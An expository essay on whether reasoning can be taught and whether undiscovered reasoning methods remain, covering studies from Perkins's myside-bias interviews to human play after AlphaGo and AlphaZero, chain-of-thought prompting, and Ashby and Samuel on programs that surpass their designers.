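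Prompting had a larger effect than the course. Perkins first asked 20 high school students to think an issue through by themselves, and they produced an average of 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. An interviewer then used general questions to ask each student for a set number of further reasons and for reasons on the other side, but gave no help with the issue itself. The students added an average of 3.8 arguments for their own side and 4.9 for the other. When they picked the two best arguments against their position, most of their choices came from the prompted part of the interview (1.55 of the two, on average). Still, only three of the 20 changed their minds.

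Simply asking people for more reasons on both sides had much less effect. In another group of 20, it raised the average number of arguments for the other side from 0.8 to 2.0, while the number for the writer's own side fell slightly. These participants wrote their answers in a classroom, and some may have been rushed, so the comparison with a one-to-one interview is rough.

The students could clearly do better than they did on their own, and some already knew the right advice. Before the interview, Perkins asked them for tips on thinking well, and five of the 20 suggested weighing pros and cons. But the students who gave more tips devoted a smaller share of their first arguments to the other side.

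Intelligence didn't help with this either. Among these 20 students, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test gave more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.53) but not for the other (−0.18, not significantly different from zero). Perkins found the same pattern in 99 college and graduate students, with correlations of 0.37 and −0.08, but not in 36 other high school students. He describes the more intelligent participants as somewhat more biased, though they gave about as many arguments for the other side as anyone else.

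### Correcting particular biases

Other researchers have tried to correct one mistake at a time, which they call debiasing. *Is Rationality Teachable?* lists several methods that worked in experiments. In one, which resembles Perkins's prompts, people wrote down reasons for and against each possible answer to a quiz question before choosing one, and they judged more accurately how likely they were to be right. Training in microeconomics helps people stop putting money into failing projects just because they have already spent money on them. Warning people about a bias reduces hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that they knew it all along, but warnings have done little against anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it.

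Another method is to teach people to translate percentages into numbers of people. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, ten are ill, and nine of them test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, 99 also test positive. So only nine of the 108 people who test positive are ill, or one in twelve. People who see only the percentages can easily neglect the base rate, which is how common the disease is, and conclude that someone who tests positive is probably ill. They make this mistake less often when the problem is stated in numbers of people, and teaching them to do the translation themselves improves their answers. They can use it on any problem of this form, and it spares them some difficult arithmetic.

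LessWrong exists largely because its members believe that people can learn to think better, and the survey's author is hopeful that they can. Regular members of the forum seem more rational than most people, but the author points out that the forum may attract rational people rather than make them more rational. The same problem arises with chess players, and only random assignment would solve it.

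Skills learned where feedback is plentiful may also depend on it, in which case they would fail where feedback is scarce and good judgement matters most. Two readers of the survey recommend learning from poker, because it rewards good estimates of probability and punishes players who can't accept a loss. Luck hides the quality of any one decision, but a regular player gets thousands of results to learn from. Someone choosing a career, or judging a political event of a kind that has never happened before, gets one result, perhaps years later.

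One reader's unpublished data on calibration are slightly relevant here. People are well calibrated when, for example, about 70 percent of the statements they hold with 70 percent confidence are true. Frequent gamblers were better calibrated than others at predicting future events but worse on questions such as whether France is bigger than Germany. This fits the idea that they had learned a skill specific to the kind of question on which they get feedback. It also fits another reader's suggestion that overconfident people are more likely to take up gambling.

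The objection has less force against explicit rules. The law of large numbers is a theorem, so the learner does not need feedback from each new field to know that it is true there. She does need feedback on whether she is applying it correctly, such as whether she should expect a student's mark to drift towards the class average or the student's own average. Another reader proposed training one group in rationality and checking after a few years whether its members were happier and had achieved more of their goals than a control group and a group trained directly in achieving goals. Tests on baseball and police chiefs can't show whether training in rationality has these effects.

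### General skills and knowledge of a subject

Educators have long disagreed about whether schools can teach thinking by itself, as a general skill, or whether people can only learn to think well about particular subjects. Lauren Resnick sets out both positions in the National Research Council's *Education and Learning to Think* (1987). One argument for a general skill is that experts in very different fields all recast a problem before solving it, break it into smaller ones, and check whether a proposed solution is consistent.

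One objection is that these habits are of little use without knowledge. An early computer program called the General Problem Solver used several of them, such as comparing its current position with its goal and choosing a step to reduce the difference. Later simulations of people writing essays or repairing electronics used the same processes. But the program could solve only a limited range of problems, because each field needs its own organised body of facts. People have the same difficulty. Political scientists argue less well about a part of the world they know little about, and readers can't check whether they have grasped the main idea of a text if they don't know enough about the topic to recognise it.

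Venezuela made an ambitious attempt to teach the general skill. In the early 1980s its government had a minister for the development of human intelligence, and its education ministry worked with Harvard University and the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman on a thinking course for seventh-grade students. Richard Herrnstein and colleagues published the evaluation in 1986. According to Lehman and colleagues, the course covered skills including organising similarities and differences, extending sequences, analysing arguments and checking for consistency, and it improved students' intelligence test scores and the quality of their written arguments. The gain in test scores is partly near transfer, since intelligence tests often ask people to extend sequences. The improvement in written arguments is more interesting because writing an argument is less like those exercises.

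The evaluation was a quasi-experiment because the researchers did not assign students to the course at random. Schonfeld (1987), in *Evaluation issues in a quasi-experiment on teaching thinking skills*, argued that they should have relied mainly on multiple regression instead of t-tests. A t-test compares two averages, while multiple regression can also adjust for differences between the groups that existed before the course. This objection makes the size of the gains less certain, but it doesn't show that they were false.

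Few thinking courses had even this much evidence behind them, and Resnick found formal evaluations rare. The most extensive figures came from Guided Design, an engineering programme at West Virginia University that taught problem solving as part of the subject. First-year engineers' grades rose from below the university average to well above it, while students' entrance scores did not change. Robert Sternberg and Kastoor Bhana reviewed several general programmes in 1986, including the Venezuelan one. In the passage that Follman quotes, they thought some were "probably not a whole lot better than snake oil", while the good ones might improve thinking skills.

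People who saw the law of large numbers applied only to measurable things improved just as much on questions about matters of taste, such as choosing a college. This suggests that reasoning isn't entirely bound to particular subjects, although Fong and colleagues suspect that lessons tailored to a narrower subject, such as sport alone, might have carried over less completely. The most general rules don't seem to be the most useful, since a course in formal logic didn't help with Wason's cards. The rules that seem to carry over best are less general than formal logic, and each covers many subjects but only one type of problem. Lehman and colleagues call them pragmatic inferential rules, and they include rules about samples, causes and obligations. Thorndike's theory of shared elements can accommodate this if the rule itself counts as the shared element.

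This suggests teaching such a rule inside a subject and then practising it on varied problems. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, describes an experiment of this kind, in which college students in an ordinary psychology class learned to distinguish correlational research from true experiments, and anecdotes from formal research. The article gives this as an example of a critical thinking skill that teachers can teach.

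People may not be able to learn every rule this way. Fong and colleagues deliberately left out problems that almost nobody answers statistically without training, and they warn that brief lessons may not help with those. Lehman and colleagues suspect that the teachable rules are mostly ones people have already partly worked out from experience, such as that one visit to a restaurant is weak evidence of how good it is. But according to Nisbett and colleagues, intuitive statistics have improved over history as well as during childhood, so a rule that nearly everyone now finds natural may once have seemed as unnatural as the rule behind Wason's card problem does today.

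## Whether better methods of reasoning remain undiscovered

Teachers can pass on only the rules that somebody has found. Gamblers had been rolling dice for thousands of years, but nobody could have taught the law of large numbers in 1600, because Jacob Bernoulli's proof did not appear until 1713. Other useful methods may still be unknown, including some that would need no new materials or greater intelligence.

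### Methods that came late

The learner who multiplied 4,997 by 5,003 relied on place-value notation, in which a digit's position determines its value. Long multiplication works because she can multiply one digit at a time and use the columns to keep track of place value. The Roman numeral MMMMCMXCVII has no columns to line up, so Romans did such calculations on a counting board. Indian mathematicians had decimal place value by about the seventh century, and European merchants mostly adopted it after 1200. An ordinary ten-year-old can now do calculations that once required a specialist.

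Symbolic algebra made a similar difference. Around 820 the mathematician al-Khwarizmi wrote his equations as sentences, such as "a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine", and sorted them into types with a separate recipe for each. Since the seventeenth century people have written x² + 10x = 39, and one formula solves every quadratic equation.

Probability is a clearer case of a method found later than it could have been. Suppose two players stake equal sums on a game won by the first to take three rounds, but have to stop when one leads two to one. In 1494 Luca Pacioli, a leading Italian mathematician, divided stakes of this kind in proportion to the rounds already won, which would give the leader two thirds. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat looked instead at what could still happen. Half the time the leader wins the next round and takes everything. The other half of the time the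 score becomes two all, and a fair share is one half. The leader should therefore get ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. Schoolchildren can follow this reasoning, and it needs no equipment that ancient gamblers lacked.

Random assignment needs even less, since a doctor only has to draw lots to decide which patients get a new treatment. But doctors didn't begin to do this regularly until after the 1940s.

Causal diagrams are more recent still. A researcher draws arrows from causes to effects, and simple rules show which factors she should hold constant. If smokers drink more coffee, she should compare smokers with smokers before blaming coffee for heart disease. But if a drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who end up with the same blood pressure would hide its benefit. The data can look identical in both cases, so she can't tell from the data alone whether to hold a factor constant.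 Judea Pearl and others worked out the general rules in the 1980s and 1990s, using little more than probability and diagrams.

The economist Alex Tabarrok named this category in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010). His main example is experimental economics, which Adam Smith could have invented but which took off only in the 1960s. In a 2026 sequel with the same title, he recalls that randomised clinical trials were also on his original list. The blog Isegoria suggests testing such ideas by asking whether a time traveller could introduce them without first building a lot of other technology. The hero of the novel *Lest Darkness Fall* does this when he brings Arabic numerals and double-entry bookkeeping to Rome under the Ostrogoths.

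### Whether there are more to find

Anyone who believed in 1600 that people had found all the useful methods would have been wrong, and so would anyone who believed it in 1900. It is tempting to conclude that the same belief is wrong today. A simple formula shows what this conclusion depends on:

overdue methods = methods that become possible per century × average wait in centuries

If one new method of reasoning becomes possible each century and people take three centuries to find each one, about three methods are possible but undiscovered at any time. These numbers are invented, and the real rate and delay may both have fallen.

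The usual reply to the historical argument is that people have already found the easy methods, so fewer now become possible. This reply has some merit. Place value helps with almost any calculation, while causal diagrams help only with questions about cause and effect, so perhaps the broadest methods came first. However, random assignment is easier to explain than algebra, and it came later. I find it more persuasive that the wait for discovery has become shorter, because millions of people now do research for a living and a good idea can reach most of them within days. If the wait fell from 300 years to 30, the expected number of overdue methods would fall from three to 0.3.

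Some of the past delays are also shorter than they look. A post on epistemic standards on the blog The Roots of Progress calls for precision in claims that an invention came late, because people otherwise end up arguing about different things. An ancient doctor could have assigned patients by lot, but without probability theory he could not have worked out whether the difference between two groups was more than luck. Randomized trials therefore had to wait for probability theory, even though they required no new materials. But this also means that each new method can make others possible.

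Other methods of reasoning were adopted long after they were discovered. In a book published in 1648, the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed dividing several hundred patients into two groups by lot, treating only one group with bloodletting, and counting the funerals in each. This was the essential idea of a randomised trial, but doctors did not use such trials routinely until three centuries later.

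The historical record is also unavoidably limited to methods that somebody eventually found. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Ideas Behind Their Time (updated)*, which extends Tabarrok's question to philosophy, mentions an attempt to compile late inventions with the help of AI, but no such list can include what is still undiscovered. The record would look the same today whether or not any useful methods remained to be found.

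A stronger argument comes from how people learn to think. The psychologist Falk Lieder suggests in *Learning to make better decisions* that people repeat ways of thinking that seem to pay off, which misleads them when luck hides how good a decision was. Careful thought is tiring immediately, but its benefits may take years to appear. Flawed reasoning can feel good if it leads people to believe they were right all along. Many people could therefore try a better method and drop it before noticing that it was better. This argument does not depend on history repeating itself, and it applies most to decisions with slow or noisy results.

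New tools also make new methods possible. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed improving a system made up of a trained human being together with "his artifacts, language, and methodology". Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, included faster and better comprehension among the gains he wanted. On this view, paper, place-value notation and long multiplication belong to one system, and a change to any of them can make new methods worthwhile. Someone with a computer can settle the interrupted game of 1654 by simulating it 10,000 times and counting how often the leader wins, which would be impractical with real dice. So people may have found all the easy methods for pencil and paper but not all the easy ones for computers.

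### Simple rules and local methods

Many psychologists think that ordinary thinking is better than it looks. The best known, Gerd Gigerenzer, studies heuristics, simple rules that usually give a good answer quickly. For example, someone catching a high ball can watch it and run so that the angle of her gaze stays about the same, which brings her to where it lands without calculating its path. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies* that working out the expected result of every option is often a bad strategy in real life because it takes far too long.

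Resource-rational analysis makes this idea precise. For a given environment and a given reasoner, the best heuristic is the one that maximises

expected value of the resulting decision − expected cost of reaching it

Spending an hour to choose a slightly better lunch scores badly on this measure. Some evidence suggests that people trade off thinking time against the quality of a decision sensibly. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants appeared to adjust how far ahead they planned from one map to the next, though the study did not establish how.

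The formula defines the best heuristics for people's limited time and memory, but people may not use them. If they already do, a new method would have to come with a new tool to help them. Researchers can check whether people use the best heuristic in any environment simple enough for a computer to find it.

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, raises a different objection on his website Meaningness: "There is no general method." People have to decide which hypotheses to consider before they can apply probability theory, for instance. Someone looking for the cause of manic depression can't consider every logically possible hypothesis, because there is one for every grain of sand in the universe. Chapman thinks that finding a good way to describe a problem is often most of the work, and that people do it with many rules of thumb, each useful for certain kinds of problem. A related result,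 the no-free-lunch theorem, shows that all search procedures perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

Chapman's examples suggest that some local methods probably remain undiscovered. As a student, he found a simple planning procedure for robots and proved that it always worked, after dozens of researchers had built complicated programs that sometimes failed. He had happened to take courses in mathematical logic, and he thinks others could have solved the problem years earlier if they had seen that logic was relevant. Later, his colleague Ajay Jain wanted to predict which drug molecules would fit into a slot in a protein. Chemists had described molecules by the bonds between their atoms, although everyone knew that the fit depended on shape. Jain described each molecule by the distances from a set of fixed points to its surface, which made the predictions much better.

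People still propose general methods of reasoning, usually on thin evidence. *The “Think It Faster” Exercise*, posted on an online forum, recommends looking back at any thinking that went slowly. You list the steps you took and the fewest steps an imaginary superintelligence would have needed, then revise both lists until the short one seems achievable. The author came to value this after spending three days on a screen design that a colleague improved dramatically in 20 minutes. There was no controlled test. The author also reports learning on one project to try the simple thing first, then forgetting to do so the next day, so even if the exercise produces good rules, people still have to recognise when to apply them.

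### Planning strategies worked out by computer

Callaway, Lieder and colleagues tested whether a computer could find better heuristics and teach them. Their participants moved a spider through a web in three steps, collecting a reward or a loss at each. The amounts were hidden, and looking at one cost a dollar of play money. Each reward or loss was at most 4 on the first step, at most 8 on the second, and either 24 or 48 on the third. The last step could therefore change the total by up to 96, compared with 24 for the first two combined.

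The computer treated planning as a series of choices. At each point, the planner has certain beliefs about the web and can either look at another location or stop and move. The computer worked backwards from the end to calculate the long-run value of every possible look, including its cost. The best strategy was simple. The planner should look at the final locations first and, on finding a 48, go there without checking anything on the way.

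During ten practice rounds, a program gave one group feedback on how they planned. When they chose a poor place to look, the program showed them a better one and made them wait, with longer waits for worse choices. A second group got feedback on their first move, and a third got none. Everyone then took a test without feedback. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing a path at random, and 100 is the score for the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

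| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same web | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning, same day | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight planning, next day | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Web in which all steps matter equally* | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

\* Participants also practised on this kind of web.

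On the original web, people who practised without feedback got 77 percent of the possible benefit. That is quite good, but it leaves a clear gap between what people work out for themselves and what they could do with the same brains. However, the strategy of working backwards from a goal was hardly a discovery. It is old advice, and untrained participants already looked at a final location first in about two thirds of rounds.

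The web in which all steps matter equally is better evidence that people lack a strategy. The best strategy for it is complicated, with changing rules about when to stop looking. Without feedback, people used a sophisticated strategy resembling it only 0.6 percent of the time.

The road-trip result is weaker than it looks. The trained group did better than people who had practised without feedback, but not significantly better than those who had feedback on their moves. The trained group used the backward strategy on 46 percent of trips, compared with 39 percent in both other groups. Before the test, the experimenters had also asked everyone to describe how the lesson of the game might help in planning a road trip. People seldom get such a hint in real life, and Callaway and colleagues regard the result as an upper limit on what to expect there.

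Their approach also needs a complete description of the problem, including how large the rewards might be and how much each look costs. They had one because they built the web, but nobody has one for choosing a career, where good strategies would matter more.

### Human Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go is a much harder test because professionals have studied it intensively for centuries. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and by 2017 other programs had also reached superhuman strength. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

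They measured the quality of each human move with KataGo, another superhuman program. KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after the move it rated best. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that leaves a 52 percent chance of winning when the best move would have left 55 percent scores 97.

The quality of moves was almost flat for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, a game's first novel move, the one that made it unlike any earlier game, was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so the penalty for novelty almost disappeared. A gain of about half a point is small for a single move, but the gains add up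 because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

Perhaps the professionals simply memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice. The rest also improved.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had become unlike any earlier game, so players could not have memorised the right reply. Moves 21 to 50 still got better.
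- Players also improved at replying to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves.
- When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier record, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

Memorising openings probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, concluded that people seem to improve when they can observe an AI's reasoning.

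Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and they leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. Using a program to rate play also favours players who have picked up programs' habits, though KataGo is so much stronger than people that its ratings deserve weight. The improvement came suddenly after decades of little change, so the programs very likely contributed to it.

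Human play still had room to improve in 2015, although an observer could easily have taken the flat line as evidence that it was near its limit, since professionals had strong incentives, excellent teachers and a clear result after every game. If experts could miss better ideas for so long under these conditions, experts in fields with worse feedback have probably missed some too.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

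In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract particular ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people. The program learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from lines it rejected.

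The researchers kept a pattern only if it passed two filters. In the first, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero studied examples of the pattern and had to get better at choosing the right move in new positions. Selection at this stage removed 97.6 percent of the patterns. The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between people and removed 27 percent of the remaining patterns because they were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero.

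Four grandmasters then worked through puzzles based on 13 of the surviving patterns. The team's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), lists Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who have both been world champion, among the four. Each grandmaster tried about four puzzles for each pattern, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles, without being told what the patterns were.

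In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and gain an advantage. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced.

All four grandmasters improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. They did better on eight patterns, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per pattern, with a standard error (the likely size of chance variation in an average) of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because the counts imply at least 0.3. The gain is still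 unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

The study also had no control group. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may start looking for strange moves in general, without having learned any particular idea. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think players this strong look for unusual moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

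Much of AlphaZero's knowledge also overlaps with what people already knew. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between what its network had learned and human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. People seem to have found much of what is worth knowing about chess, and AlphaZero often differs in how it combines familiar ideas and when it prioritizes one over another. Its new ideas are about chess, so they support Chapman's view that there are many local methods better than they support the hope of a general one.

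### Writing out the steps

Language models are an entire class of reasoners that was missing a simple method. In 2022, researchers found that large models solved many more arithmetic word problems when the prompt included worked examples with every step written out, a technique that became known as chain-of-thought prompting. Even an instruction to think step by step helped a great deal. The models' weights did not change, so the gain came from the method alone.

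Writing out intermediate steps helps a model for much the same reason that pencil and paper help a person. A model does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so it has little opportunity to work out the product of 4,997 and 5,003 if it has to answer immediately. If it writes the partial products first, it can use them in later steps.

The method was new only to the models. Schoolteachers had told pupils to show their working for generations, and the training text contained many worked solutions. The models were like the students in Perkins's interviews, who could give many more arguments for the other side when prompted. The delay was also much shorter than the centuries people took to develop probability, since large models of this kind had been available for only about two years.

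Developers have since built chain-of-thought reasoning into training through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The resulting models write long chains of steps without being asked, often checking and correcting their work, so telling them to think step by step adds little. Chain-of-thought prompting shows that a reasoner can be capable of using a method without doing so, but it gives little reason to think that people are missing an equally simple method.

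### Whether people could use them

In the resource-rational formula, the best heuristic depends on the resources that thinking uses, which differ between thinkers, so a method can be excellent for a machine and bad for a person. Schut and colleagues make this point about chess in their preprint. People often choose a safe, simple move because they might go wrong in a complicated position, while AlphaZero can do the necessary calculation. A grandmaster who chose complicated positions as readily as AlphaZero does could play worse.

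Experience can also make new strategies harder to adopt. One AlphaZero pattern involved giving up material for space on the board. A grandmaster found the right move in the first round of puzzles, then rejected it in the second because the opponent could hold on to an extra pawn. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters trusted familiar strategies more, even when they had understood the new one.

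People in the planning experiments also had trouble learning complicated strategies. On the web in which all steps matter equally, training raised the use of the sophisticated strategy from 0.6 to only 17 percent, though scores rose by about 18 points. Most people apparently learned something simpler that still helped. In another experiment, showing people the better choice and imposing a delay raised the average score from 76 to 88, but neither made a significant difference alone. People also kept using the backward strategy where it had no particular advantage.

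There is therefore good evidence that people have missed usable methods within particular subjects. The best evidence comes from Go, because the improvement was large, lasted for years and appeared in real games that people played without help. The evidence for another undiscovered method as broad as place value or probability is almost entirely historical. Such a method may well exist, but no experiment has yet found one. If it needs much more memory or calculation than people can manage, they will have to run it on a computer.

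## How a program can outperform the people who designed it

In 1952 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer without searching any deeper. If the designer could see only three moves ahead, the machine would also be limited to three.

*Learning to Play*, a 2026 book on reinforcement learning and games, recounts that Alan Turing tried to run his chess program on a Ferranti Mark 1 in 1952, when hardly any machine could play chess. The computer couldn't execute it, so he worked through the instructions by hand, taking about half an hour per move. His program already searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions. If a machine and its designer search equally well, the machine can win only by scoring positions better than the designer does.

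### Variation, results and retention

Ashby thought a chess machine could develop better judgement the way species evolve better bodies. It would vary its play at random, score each variation by the results of games, and keep what won. Suppose the designer believes a bishop is worth three pawns. The machine tries values of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, plays a thousand games with each, and finds 3.5 wins most often. It now judges bishops better than its designer does, and it can win without looking further ahead.

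When Ashby presented the argument at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, the engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that randomness adds no information and that a machine trying the possibilities systematically would do as well.

They were right about randomness, since trying the five bishop values in order works as well as choosing them at random. Ashby's demonstration machine, the homeostat, is also evidence for their view. It kept four needles centred by changing its internal settings until the needles were stable, and it took the new settings from a table of random numbers with about 300,000 combinations. The table was fixed in advance, so any other list of the same combinations would have worked.

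Ashby's conclusion still holds despite the objection, because the machine learns from the results of the games however it chooses what to try. The introduction to a later reprint of his work, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, summarizes his 1952 journal article as arguing that a machine that uses information from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer put in, and that its true designer is therefore the person together with the environment.

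Randomness is also useful when there are too many possibilities to try. Twenty numbers with five possible values each have about 95 trillion combinations. A machine working through them in order would spend its first 3,125 trials changing only the last five numbers, while a random sample would vary all twenty from the start.

### Intelligence as selection

Ashby turned this into a general account of intelligence in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), in which ideas are easy to generate and intelligence consists in choosing among them. A long enough random sequence contains every answer. He calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules counted as symbols, a cubic centimetre of air would produce a particular short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may write cos²x + sin²x = 1, but is just as likely to write that it equals 2.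 A child who learns mathematics writes fewer equations, because they no longer write the wrong versions.

The designer of a problem-solving machine can specify what counts as a solution and leave the larger choice, finding one, to the machine. Ashby compared the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select with a medieval engineer's belief that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. A man shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Selection can also happen in two stages. In Ashby's example, a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to call Green, a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000).

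This works only if recognising a solution is easier than finding one, as it is with checkmate. Ashby hoped to use his amplifier on society, for example to find a way of organising it that kept unemployment below 100,000 people and violent crimes below ten a week. Those targets are easy to state, but testing a single arrangement on a real country could take years.

Ashby considered how long a search would take. If a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, no machine could try every combination. If the machine can settle each part separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby expected that many practical problems could be divided at least partly in this way. He thought chess was an unusually awkward test because moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

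### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program he had built that improved in roughly the way Ashby had proposed. It scored each position with a weighted sum of terms such as mobility and the advantage in pieces. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further when captures were pending, then chose the move with the best outcome, assuming its opponent would also play well.

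The program learned partly by storing about 53,000 positions with their scores. If one of these turned up at the end of a three-move search, the stored score already reflected three further moves, so the program in effect searched six moves ahead. This gave it good openings and better endings but did little for its middle game, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

Changing the weights was the more important method. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same scoring rule throughout a game, while Alpha revised its rule after every move. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's rule. After Alpha had lost about three times, the program drastically changed Alpha's rule, in case small changes could no longer improve it.

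The result of a whole game reveals little about which move was the mistake, so Samuel had the program learn from the difference between a position's immediate score and its score after looking ahead. A crude scoring rule is more reliable several moves later, when a vague advantage may have become an extra piece. If a position scores +2 immediately but +6 after the program looks ahead, the terms that counted in its favour probably deserved more weight, and the terms that counted against it deserved less. Over many such corrections, the immediate score gets closer to the look-ahead score.

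After eight to ten hours of play, the program could beat Samuel. This doesn't meet Ashby's condition, because the program could follow a series of captures up to 20 moves deep, probably much further than Samuel could. Alpha's wins against Beta are closer to what Ashby had in mind, because both players searched by the same rules and differed only in how they scored positions.

Samuel supplied much of what his checkers program relied on. The program chose 16 terms at a time from his list of 38 and replaced those that proved least useful, but it couldn't invent new ones. Samuel knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so, and he couldn't define some concepts that experts seemed to use. He also fixed the sign of the piece advantage. With the sign reversed, the program would have become better and better at giving its pieces away. In a follow-up paper, Samuel reported that the program had improved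 greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters.

### Wiener and Samuel on what comes out of a machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, thought checkers programs refuted the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". The programs could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and opponents reported that the programs showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted different aspects of strategy.

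Samuel, the programmer, disagreed in a reply published in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of it. Apart from malfunctions, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Newspapers reported this as reassurance from IBM, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.

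The two men agreed on how well the program played, since Samuel had written that it learned to beat him, but they meant different things by putting something into a program. A programmer who writes instructions for long multiplication has, in one sense, put in the product of 4,997 and 5,003, because it follows from her instructions, but she may not know what it is. Samuel had put in his program's strategy in the same sense, though he couldn't play that way himself, so his principle is compatible with a machine that far exceeds its designer.

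Samuel thought that anyone who rejected his view must believe either in magic or that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Many people accept the second option, and even if it is true, pupils still surpass their teachers.

Wiener was more concerned with control. Even if people can understand everything a machine does, it may act faster than they can understand it, so their criticism may come too late. Samuel still disagreed. In comments drafted in 1981, he called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession", though he expected computers to take over many tasks that only people could then do.

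### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Samuel's method of training the first glance to match the look-ahead reappeared on a far larger scale in AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. The original AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and learned only by playing Go against itself, repeating these steps:

1. A neural network takes in the position. It gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
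2. The program searches ahead from that position, using the network's probabilities to decide which moves to explore and its estimates to judge where they lead.
3. The program plays one of the moves that the search favoured, and continues until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's preferences and its estimates move towards the actual result.
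5. The improved network guides the next round of games.

At each point in the search, the program explores the move with the highest value of

average estimate so far + c × network's probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where c is a constant that the designers chose. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network likes but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the visits add up. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. After 1,600 visits, the search may have spent 400 on the first move, 1,100 on the second and 100 on the third, because the first move turned out to lose a group of stones. Training then pushes the network towards 25, 69 and 6 percent. Next time it will favour the second move immediately, and the search can start from there and look for something better still.

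The search can correct the network even though it relies on the network's estimates. The rules of Go determine who won each finished game, regardless of what the network predicted. The search also combines hundreds of estimates of later positions, many of which are easier to judge than the current one.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by nearly the same procedure. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it did not win by searching more positions.

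AlphaGo Zero also provides a strict version of Ashby's test. Its network can choose moves without any search, and when it played this way, it had about the same rating as the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. Very probably, none of AlphaGo Zero's designers could have played that well without reading ahead, so the answer to Ashby's question is yes.

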